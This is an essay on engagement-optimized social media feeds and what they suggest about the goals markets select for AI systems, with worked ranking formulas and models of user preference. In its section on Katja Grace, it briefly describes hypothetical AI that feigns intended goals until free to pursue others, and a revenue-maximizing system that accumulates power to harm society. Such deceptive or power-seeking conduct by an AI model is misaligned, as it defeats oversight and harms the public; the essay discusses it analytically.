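# Engagement-optimized feeds as a precedent for the goals that markets select in AI

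## The argument that market success shows good goals, and why feeds are cited against it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts or videos, by predicting how that person will respond. Examples include the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix's rows of suggestions. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, puts Facebook's use at about a billion hours a day in 2017 and cites a similar claim by YouTube for 2019. Feeds come up often in debates about artificial intelligence because many critics believe that companies built them to maximize the wrong thing and prospered anyway.

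The wrong thing, on this view, is engagement, meaning users' recorded clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. A company cannot directly measure whether its app did someone any good, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something wanted but hard to measure. Engineers then improve the product through A/B tests, in which they show two versions to randomly chosen groups of live users and ship whichever does better on the chosen measure. Commercial selection is the same kind of sorting on a larger scale, in which firms keep, extend or drop designs according to use and revenue.

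Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Time spent on a feed may track how much people value it when nobody is trying to raise that number, but track it less well after engineers have worked for years to do so.

A software system's "goal" can mean just the outcome its behaviour reliably tends to bring about, even if the system doesn't want anything and its makers intended something else. The dispute is over whether commercial selection brings that outcome close to what customers want.

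### The optimistic argument

People who trust the market argue that customers notice when a product fails them and stop using it, so a firm whose AI system has goals far from what its customers want will lose money until it repairs or withdraws the system. They conclude that a system millions of people have kept choosing must have goals at or near what those people want. The general mechanism is an old one in economics. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay on market economies, describes it with wiper blades. When bad weather breaks more of them, prices rise and manufacturers make more. If an incumbent or even a whole industry fails to satisfy consumers, an entrepreneur can start a rival company.

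Several writers have applied this argument directly to AI. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) imagined a domestic robot that has to feed hungry children from an empty fridge. It cooks the family cat because it has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell expected one such incident to end the domestic robot industry, so he argued that manufacturers have a huge incentive to get human values right long before anyone builds machines far more intelligent than people. He made the same case in *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry* and predicted that moral philosophy would become a key industry sector.

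Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Want to win the AGI race?* that the binding constraint on releasing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) could well be the developer's ability to align it, or make its goals match what people want. A solution might then be worth a lot of money. His argument relies on society's concern for safety as well as customers' preferences, so it would still hold if customers alone turned out to be poor judges. A reader's comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional claims more bluntly that markets would basically solve everyday alignment problems, because these problems would make models unreliable in many settings and so appear as flaws in capability. The commenter still thought this analysis supported having governments and other third parties test models for catastrophic risks before release.

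The cat example suits the optimist because everyone can see what happened and which machine did it, and the loss falls on the household that bought the robot. If any of those features is missing, the incentive is weaker. Russell himself has given examples of this. NZ Herald reported that he described the fossil fuel industry as something like an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing profit, at the expense of preferences such as preserving the environment. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of his book *Human Compatible*, he also uses Facebook to illustrate the trouble with optimizing one easily described quantity when people want something richer. The two views are consistent, because an industry can have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that makes headlines and little reason to correct a harm that builds up slowly or falls on someone else.

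### How near is near enough

The optimistic argument concludes that successful products have goals "at or near" what customers want, and much depends on how close "near" is. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) examines this more closely than most. The essay lists gaps in the usual case for expecting an existential catastrophe, in which AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

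One gap concerns small differences in values. People would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. "Human values" is therefore a region rather than a point. Grace argued that a future decided by an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse in expectation than one decided by some other human. A larger region around it contains values that ordinary incentives can keep in check, as they do with ill-meaning people who behave because misbehaving would not benefit them. She called the distance between a trained system's values and human values *d*. Safety requires *d* to be small enough rather than zero, and she said nobody knows how small that is.

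Grace had some reasons to expect a small *d*. More training data shrinks it, and image generators have learned human faces well enough that they almost never leave out something as essential as the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget an essential part, whereas a system that learns from many examples is more likely to make slight errors throughout. The chief exception she named is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue different ones. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

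The same essay contains a commercial version of the argument. Buyers have reason to avoid a slightly misaligned system, which does the job they want less well, or one whose goals nobody can verify, which is risky even if its goals are fine. Grace expected economic pressure to favour systems that achieve much of what users want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefits. She added that the result would probably be more agency, meaning more independent pursuit of goals, than is best for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people.

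However, the case Grace was criticizing, as she set it out, includes the point that terrible goals that are useful for a time appear easy to find. An advanced AI system with the sole objective "maximize company revenue" might profit its owner for years, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Its goal would stay the same while its power to act on that goal grew. A market test in the early years would return a good result, because the cheapest way for the system to raise revenue then was to serve customers.

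Grace replied by applying the same argument to corporations. They have goals that clearly differ from humanity's, abilities far beyond any individual's, and a tendency to seek power, yet people do not usually regard them as an existential threat. Their goals overlap with human goals enough that many people are broadly glad they exist. She also sketched a world in which some AI systems work to maximize Amazon's market share within broad legality. Everyone buys incredible amounts from Amazon and often wonders whether it is too much, but murder is never a good strategy for selling more. Critics describe feeds in a similar way, except that their concern is hours rather than purchases. The sketch reflects badly on the goals that markets select, but the world it describes still gets by. Grace ended by guessing that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone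 could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The argument from feeds

Feeds are attractive to critics of the optimistic argument because they are a real case with billions of users, where the revenue maximizer is a thought experiment. An AI assistant, for this purpose, is a product built on a large language model that answers requests and carries out tasks for a user. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

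1. Companies optimized their feeds for engagement, because engagement paid.
2. Engagement departs from users' interests.
3. The departure did real harm.
4. Market success kept engagement in place as the target.
5. Markets select AI assistants in a relevantly similar way.

Vendrov and Nixon wrote that the most popular recommender systems optimize for metrics that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users, and that these are only weakly correlated with what users care about. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, proposed that the correlation is weak because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person than considered judgments. That makes them easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour will learn mostly from them. The bias can then reinforce itself,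 because the ranking changes what people see and their reactions become new training data. On this account, the software works as designed, and the mismatch is between the behaviour a company can record and what people value on reflection.

The advocates' evidence of harm is weaker. Vendrov and Nixon originally listed damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization among the side effects. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence linking recommender systems to concrete harms was quite weak and speculative, but maintained that their main argument did not depend much on it. Five years later, Lerman cited consistent associations between heavier use of digital platforms and poor mental health, but acknowledged that researchers still debate whether social media causes the harm. A reader can therefore accept that engagement is a flawed proxy without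 accepting that it did great damage.

The fourth premise concerns commercial selection. Vendrov and Nixon asked why, if better feeds would make people better off, no company had built them and collected the profit. They saw three possible structural explanations: such feeds are not worth much money, they are extremely difficult and expensive to make, or the solution is a public good, in which firms underinvest because rivals can use it too. They settled on a mixture of difficulty and public good, and expected companies to invest heavily once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. They also gave about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. If they were right, the market was slow to find better goals but did not consistently favor bad ones. The premise requires the stronger claim that firms would keep the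 proxy even if a workable replacement were available.

Later developments give some support to each side. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, recount that early recommender systems aggressively optimized for clicks, views or likes, and that researchers and platforms later recognized how often these signals diverge from users' longer-term interests. Platforms turned towards "long-term value" but mostly measured it by retention and sustained engagement, so the target changed somewhat but was still a measure of use.

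Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, also make the most direct case for applying the lesson of feeds to assistants. Developers train language models partly on conversational ratings and on choices between pairs of answers, which record whether a person liked a response in the moment but not whether it was good for them over months. Denton and colleagues warn against reducing the targets for generative AI to engagement or continued use. Their perspective paper draws on other people's studies, and they mainly criticize how developers train models, which could go wrong even in a company that didn't need revenue. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* adds the commercial half of the comparison, observing that OpenAI and Anthropic are building products that have to sell and hold market share, and that this complicates aligning them.

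### What one precedent can prove

The first four premises, if true, are enough without the fifth to refute the claim that market success guarantees good goals, because one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The severity of the harm still matters, because the optimist claimed only that goals would be *near* what customers want. If engagement is a tolerable stand-in for what users value, then the goals of feeds are close to what users want, and feeds support Grace's argument.

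Few careful optimists need a guarantee, however. They can retreat to the claim that success is evidence of good goals, and Bayes' rule shows how much room that leaves them:

odds of good goals, given success = prior odds × P(success if goals are good) ÷ P(success if goals are bad)

Feeds show that products with bad goals can succeed, so success alone doesn't prove that a product's goals are good. It can still be evidence. If products with good goals succeed three times as often as products with bad ones, a product that started with a 50% chance of having good goals has a 75% chance once it succeeds. The example of feeds barely changes the estimate of that ratio, which requires knowing how often success and good goals occur without each other across many products. Someone who had no idea what share of successful products have bad goals, picked one at random and found that it had bad goals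 could conclude only that the share is probably between 22% and 97%.

Feeds are not a random sample of what markets select. People cite them because they seem to have gone wrong, and rarely mention products for which commercial selection worked well, such as wiper blades. A fair count would include both kinds, and its result would depend heavily on which products one chose to count. Customers can judge a wiper blade the first time it rains, but feeds may do harm that builds slowly and is hard to trace to any one evening's use, which would leave customers little to act on. Feeds should count for more than a long list of products like wiper blades if AI assistants resemble feeds in that respect, and for much less if they don't.

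## What feeds were optimized for, and who chose it

The argument from feeds begins with the premise that companies optimized their feeds for engagement because engagement was profitable. Outsiders can check a good deal of this, since the companies have described their systems in papers and blog posts, and X (formerly Twitter) has put much of its ranking code online. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains how these systems work in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a good technical introduction published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. He thinks the major platforms' systems are far more alike than different, and that almost all rank posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them.

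### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

When someone opens an app, the software first runs a quick, rough search for candidate posts, because the platform may hold billions, too many to score while the user waits. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that Twitter's candidate pool in 2023 held about 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed.

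A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. Engineers train the model on records of past behaviour, so its estimates roughly reflect how similar users responded to similar posts. Ranking engineers at several firms call the predicted probability of a like "p-like", according to testimony published by MIT IDE (2021), a research group on the digital economy.

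The software next combines the predictions into one number per post, usually with a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The software sorts the posts by this score, which is the feed's ranking objective, and makes some adjustments, for example to stop one prolific account from filling the screen. It then logs what the user does, and engineers use the log to retrain the model. Narayanan estimated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their response to more than half a million videos.

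In this invented example, users can like or reply to two posts. Post A is a pretty photograph that many people would like but few would reply to. Post B is a complaint about parking that fewer people would like but more would argue with in replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a reply's weight is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
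| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, the photograph ranks first. With replies weighted 15, the parking complaint ranks first by a wide margin, and any reply weight above 1.5 would be enough to put it there. The model's predictions are the same in both cases. Only the reply weight differs, and a person at the company sets it.

### Three places where a proxy enters

A model can only learn to predict what the company records, which includes likes but not whether someone is glad the next morning to have read something. Narayanan points out that engagement gives companies feedback on every post, which advertising revenue and users' long-term happiness do not. Companies also favour the kinds of engagement that produce the most data. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who wrote in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, even though the site also had thumbs-up buttons and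 surveys, because there were orders of magnitude more records of watching.

Li and Gao point out that a model can forecast a user's reactions, but the platform must judge how much weight to give each one. Even a perfect forecast of replies would not settle whether a reply should count as much as 15 likes or half a like.

**The metric used to judge A/B tests.** An engineer who thinks replies should count for more in a feed's ranking can A/B test the change. Whether it passes depends on the company's metric, such as how many people open the app each day or how long they stay.

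Commercial selection acts mainly through this last proxy. Advertisers don't pay for a particular reply weight, so revenue doesn't directly determine the formula. But a firm that tries many versions of its feed and keeps those that raise daily use will, over the years, end up with targets and weights that raise daily use, whatever its engineers intended. The firm applies the same test to a change meant to help people keep in touch with their friends as it does to a guess. A company can therefore sincerely want to serve its users and still drift from that goal if its metric is slightly off.

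A/B tests miss some effects, too. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app for six months and then realizes it has done them no lasting good. The company will have made many changes in that time and usually can't say which one drove the user away, because it rarely runs a test for that long. Facebook did run some long tests, and in one, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Even a long test may miss any damage a feed does to public life, because that damage reaches both groups in the experiment and so doesn't appear as a difference between them.

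Companies often treat return visits as a sign that users are satisfied. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter's engineers said their metrics and user surveys both showed that people were happier when the best tweets came first. They said people also had more conversations and were more likely to return because they found Twitter more useful, informative and fun. It's reasonable to infer satisfaction from return visits if people come back for those reasons, but the visits alone can't show that they do.

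### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube made the best-known change of proxy. Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team prioritized video views above everything else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the engineers applied machine learning to the recommender to maximize clicks, and views surged. They then looked at user behavior and found that many people were hopping from one video to the next without settling on any, partly because the recommendations were often a poor fit.

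Uploaders had also learned what got clicks. Narayanan recalls that misleading or sexualized thumbnails (the still images that advertise videos) became ubiquitous. The "reply girls", who became notorious for this, posted responses to popular videos so that YouTube would list theirs beside the originals, and used thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked and soon left, but a system that counted clicks scored each visit as a success.

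On 12 March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that it would favour videos that kept viewers watching. It compared its old method to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Later that year, YouTube extended the change to search, as Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

YouTube was open about its commercial aims. In a post on why it focused on watch time, it noted that its viewers watched over four billion hours a month, but that the average household also watched several hours of television a day. It said it had "a lot of growing to do" if it was to become the most important medium in more people's lives. In the same post, it complained that the old system had rewarded videos people clicked on and then abandoned.

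In 2016 YouTube engineers published the model they were by then using to predict watch time. The blogger acolyer (2016), in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, describes the method as weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression can learn the odds of a click, which are the number of times people clicked on a video divided by the number of times they saw it and didn't. The engineers kept that machinery but counted each click by the time the person then spent watching, so the model learned a different ratio:

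learned odds = total watch time ÷ number of showings without a click

Since most showings don't lead to a click, this comes close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A clickbait video gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 12 seconds on average, for a total of 20 minutes watched. A better video gets 20 clicks, and viewers watch for five minutes each, for a total of 100 minutes. The click model ranks the clickbait well ahead. The watch-time model reverses the order, giving the clickbait 20 ÷ 900, or about 0.02 minutes, and the better video 100 ÷ 980, or about 0.10 minutes.

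*Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (hardikp, 2017) reports that the engineers also used watch time to judge their live A/B tests. YouTube therefore used the new proxy both as the prediction target and to decide which models to launch, so a model that predicted watch time well and raised it in testing would pass.

Both sides of the wider debate can cite this episode. Optimists can point out that YouTube noticed its proxy, clicks, was failing users and replaced it within about a year. The replacement was probably better for viewers, since few people sit through a video that has tricked them. But the A/B tests of the time didn't prompt the change. The system was succeeding at maximizing clicks, and people had to look beyond clicks to see the problem. Watch time was still a form of engagement, and it suited a company that wanted some of television's audience. YouTube's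 business interests and its viewers' interests aligned here, so the episode doesn't show which the company would have put first if they had conflicted.

Other platforms made similar choices. In 2018 Facebook adopted a weighted sum of interactions, which it called "meaningful social interactions", and YouTube itself later added satisfaction surveys. Less is known about TikTok. Narayanan writes that its reported formula combines predicted likes, comments and play time, and that whether people watch a video to the end is a strong signal. He took the popularity of videos under 15 seconds as indirect evidence for that signal, because short videos are easier to finish.

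### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that it was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. The formula was a weighted sum in which a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, a figure Social Media Today also listed. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply the author engaged with counted 150 times as much.

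These weights multiply the probability that a viewer will take each action, not a count of actions, so a post does not gain 13.5 points each time someone replies. People reply much less often than they like, so a reply needs a larger weight to affect the score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the repository with the help of AI, reports that this reason is stated explicitly in the code published in August 2026. In that release, the weight for reporting a post is −234. A 1-in-10,000 chance that a particular viewer will report the post therefore lowers its score by about 0.023 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like adds. A claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, but it compares the weights without accounting for the probabilities.

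Narayanan approved of parts of the 2023 formula. It gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", which let users control what the feed left out. It also appeared to ignore how long someone paused on a post while scrolling. He thought that using such pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never share. But the code also multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. Still, the company was selling a boost that is not a proxy for anything users want from a feed.

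X has since disclosed more. A large update in 2025 brought its language model, Grok, into moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where running code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. In January 2026 X published a new system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that a Grok-based model had replaced every signal that engineers had previously designed by hand. The model now worked from a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions.

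X was still using weights after all this. On 13 August 2026 it published their current values, the Russian journalist Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to his headline, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. Li and Gao note that the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5 and that the system still added up the weighted predictions. JOPR counts about sixty predictions that the model now makes for each post, covering actions from following the author to muting them.

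One of the sixty is how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post, with a weight of 0.004 per second. Narayanan had been glad not to find this signal, which X now uses. A post predicted to hold someone's attention for ten seconds gains 0.04 points, as much as it would gain from an 8% chance of a like. The practical effect depends on the model's typical predictions, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the Grok systems that predict rule violations, saying that bad actors could exploit them. Bekavac and Mayer point out that, with code releases in general, outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

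Other platforms have given less detail. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language, which is much less detailed than a table of weights. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was working to merge large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a statement that describes the technology but not what it is optimized for.

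Li and Gao argue that the way a feed combines its predictions deserves as much attention as the weights. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, and the weights determine how many are enough. They rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation using posts from the 2024 US election and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to narrow the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding back posts unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations did narrow it, with no loss of engagement in the simulation. The result depends on treating a reply as a thoughtful act and a repost as a quick one, which seems too generous to many replies on X. Still, it shows that a company using the same predictions can choose how to combine them as well as how to weight them.

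### Choosing the target without choosing the posts

Engagement was the core of the ranking objective on every large platform whose workings are known in any detail, though never the whole of it. Narayanan notes that the part that calculates engagement may be only a small fraction of the code, and that much of the rest exists because developers knew engagement was a limited proxy. It is harder to establish why platforms chose it. Engagement brought in revenue, and YouTube said openly that it wanted more of people's time, but engagement was also the easiest thing to measure, and engineers could believe that it reflected what users wanted.

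Companies did not choose everything their feeds promoted. In 2010, Facebook's engineers still decided by hand that photos should generally rank above text. Their formula, EdgeRank, also considered a post's age and the user's closeness to whoever posted it. Once machine learning replaced that formula, engineers decided which reactions counted, and the model learned what provoked them. Narayanan believes engineers have had very little control over the effects since then. He thinks it stayed that way because of the convictions that a platform should be neutral between kinds of content and that the algorithm can identify what people want better than its designers can.

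Some online advertisements show earwax or toenail fungus. Narayanan considers it almost certain that these come from optimizing click rates, not from malicious marketers. Click rates are so low that a little morbid curiosity is enough to make an advertisement successful. Although no one at the advertising networks needed to choose these images, people did choose to optimize for clicks, and they knew that a click was only a proxy for interest.

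The same was true of watch time and of the weight on replies. Twitter kept its weights in a file separate from the main code because its engineers changed them so often. The engineers could read in that file what they had set the trained model to maximize, even though they could not have predicted every post it would push to the top.

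## What counts as a user's real interests

The second premise of the argument from feeds is that engagement departs from users' interests. Testing this requires a standard for those interests beyond users' behaviour, because if whatever people click on counts as what they want, a feed that maximizes clicks gives them what they want by definition.

Revealed preference is what a person appears to want, judging by what they do. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Reflective preference is what they would endorse after careful thought, including in hindsight. Welfare is how well their life goes for them, which they may misjudge even after careful thought.

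Economists have tended to trust behaviour over words. Stafford explains in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* that they do so because people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in town and then buy their books online. Stafford thinks this reasoning is only partly right.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone opens a video app at 10 p.m., means to watch for half an hour, scrolls until 2 a.m. and regrets it. Their revealed preference was for four hours of videos. Their stated preference depends on when someone asks, since at 1 a.m. they might well have said they wanted another video. Their reflective preference is for the half hour, and their welfare probably suffered too, because they lost sleep. But regret can mislead, because by morning only the tiredness is left, and some people feel guilty about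 any evening they didn't spend usefully. A better test would be whether they would plan the same evening again, remembering both the fun and the tiredness.

Another person says they want documentaries but watches comedies and enjoys them. Here the stated preference may be misleading, either because the person is giving the answer that sounds better or because they are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a well-known psychology study in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately when they knew only how a stranger had reacted to it than when they knew what the event would be like.

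Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A comedy is a guilty pleasure if the viewer enjoys it but wishes they didn't. If they are happy to enjoy it, the feed has done nothing wrong by showing it. A documentary may be what Ashton and Franklin call a "guilty hatred", something the viewer dislikes but wishes they liked. Two people with the same viewing history and survey answers could have different meta-preferences.

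Stated preferences are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared what 698 users of a news recommender said interested them with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But when each user's stated categories were compared with their most-clicked ones, on average only about 23% of the categories on either list were on both. The paper's interpretation is that people can name their main interests but not the full range of what they read.

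The third case is someone who reads about a war every morning, feels worse for it and wants to go on reading because they think they ought to know. Their revealed, stated and reflective preferences are all to keep reading, which conflicts with their welfare only if welfare means mood. A feed designed to keep this person cheerful would hide the war from them, and they would resent that if they found out. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) cites a useful distinction between a person's interests, meaning what is best for them, and values, meaning what is morally right.

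Some clicks on upsetting news don't reflect what the user values. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers selected people for this gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is. When these users built a news feed for an imaginary person, they prioritized accuracy and diversity but also included entertaining and personally relevant posts. They found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximize engagement.

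Reflective preference gives the most sensible answer in all three cases. By that standard, the late night was a mistake, the comedies are fine if the viewer is happy on reflection to watch them, and the war news stays. But *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, so their reflective preferences may depend on how someone prompts them to reflect. A feed can also change what people want. Someone whose feed turned them into a chess player may be delighted, and Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate a welcome change like this from an unwelcome or manipulative one. This test works less well if the feed has changed the meta-preferences too.

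### Costs to the user and costs to other people

An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves and fail to weigh when choosing, such as the sleep lost by scrolling until 2 a.m. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone else. If posts that mock the other political party lead a user to treat their neighbours with more contempt, the neighbours bear an externality, even if the user enjoys the posts and endorses them on reflection.

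Evidence about users' wellbeing bears mainly on internalities, and evidence about polarization largely on externalities. The optimist claims that successful products have goals close to what their *customers* want. Internalities count directly against that claim, but externalities don't, because a factory can give its customers exactly what they want and still pollute a river. If feeds polarize a country while pleasing every user, they show that markets can select goals that are bad for society, which is a different and possibly worse failure.

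Public Citizen's *Galle Paper*, which reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Brian Galle, describes harm to others as a standard justification for government action. People agree less about whether governments should intervene when people harm themselves, partly for philosophical reasons and partly because critics doubt that governments know enough to correct such harm.

### How more engagement can mean less value

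A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of feeds based on this misunderstanding. It assumes that the platform, like the host, wants to make people happy but can see only what they consume. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

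Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that impulse may keep the user there longer than planned. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones.

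In a simplified example with invented numbers, the deliberate self decides only whether to open the app, and after each item there is a fixed chance that the user goes on to another. The time each item takes would be worth 0.8 to the user elsewhere.

| Feed | Value per item | Chance of another item | Expected items | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 × (3 − 0.8) = 2.75 |
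| B | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.0 |
| B with worse items | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −1.0 |

Feed B gets eight times as much engagement as feed A, although a visit to A is worth more. If the value of B's items falls to 0.7, a visit leaves the user worse off, so a deliberate user stays away and B loses all its engagement. The possibility of exit therefore limits how bad B can get. But the value of B's items could fall to 0.81 and the user would still visit, gaining only 0.1 each time. Competition would help more than exit alone, because a user who could visit A instead would choose it.

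The full model separates two reasons for a long visit. The first is that the deliberate self is still interested, which happens with probability *q* after each item. The second is "moreishness", the probability *p* that an item makes the impulsive self want one more. While the deliberate self is interested, each item brings an average value *v* and costs *W* in time. Once that interest runs out, the user gets nothing from further items but goes on paying *W* for each one until the impulse fails. This gives:

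expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

When *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a user of a feed with no moreishness (*p* = 0) sees two items on average and gains 4. At *p* = 0.5 they see three and gain 3. At *p* = 0.8 they see six and gain nothing, and above that they stop coming. A platform that adjusted only moreishness to maximize the length of visits would choose 0.8, which triples their length and eliminates the user's gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing visit length in this way leaves the user with no gain whatever the starting values, as long as the feed was worth using to begin with. If the platform raised moreishness slightly too far, engagement would climb steadily and then vanish as the user quit entirely.

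Engagement also rises when a feed gets better. Items that are more valuable and hold the deliberate self's interest for longer make visits both longer and more worthwhile, and the platform can't distinguish this from moreishness by timing visits. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement serves the user almost as well as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad. The model therefore shows how the second premise could be true, but we need evidence to determine whether real feeds are more like chips or salad.

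### Whether users can steer the feed

Users can influence their recommendations by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In the paper's model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and their impulsive self determines for how long. For example, someone may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If they play those songs whenever the service suggests them, the service has no reason to suggest anything else. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later.

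When enough other listeners favour the tempting songs, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who looks further ahead than a critical horizon:

critical horizon = value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If calm music is worth 10 to the user and the singer is worth 8, the user must look more than five recommendations ahead for steering to be worthwhile. If the singer is worth 9, they must look more than ten ahead, because they have less to gain. Users who don't look that far ahead accept whatever the service offers, and it learns to keep offering the same thing. A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier. Suppose the singer is worth 8, the singer's songs hold the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button reduces the user's benefit by 0.5. The threshold then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25. Shirali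 assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm fully understands their strategies, so steering a real feed is likely to be harder.

Few people seem to tell a feed what they want without prompting. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people say what they want more or less of on YouTube Shorts and adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, the extension prompted some to reflect as they scrolled and left the others to take the initiative. Those who got prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14 times. Videos that people wanted made up 49% of the feed with prompts and 20% without. The trial was very small, but it suggests that people may leave a feed alone even when it isn't showing them what they want.

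### The measurement objection

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon's essay that it was unclear what it would mean for such a system to be "aligned". People would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones, so in that sense the systems are already aligned. The engineer saw no way to tell whether anyone was making progress beyond that without a way to measure it. Asking users doesn't help much, because few of them rate anything. If Netflix followed users' stated preferences and more of them cancelled, the engineer asked, would that mean their true preference was not to subscribe?

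Comparing a feed with random videos is a weak test, since feed B easily passes it and still gives the user less than feed A. The measurement problem is harder, but Kleinberg and colleagues offer several partial answers. Checking whether engagement is a good guide takes far fewer survey responses than ranking every video by survey. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did, or insert a break and see how many leave immediately. Longer visits from a shrinking number of users are another warning sign.

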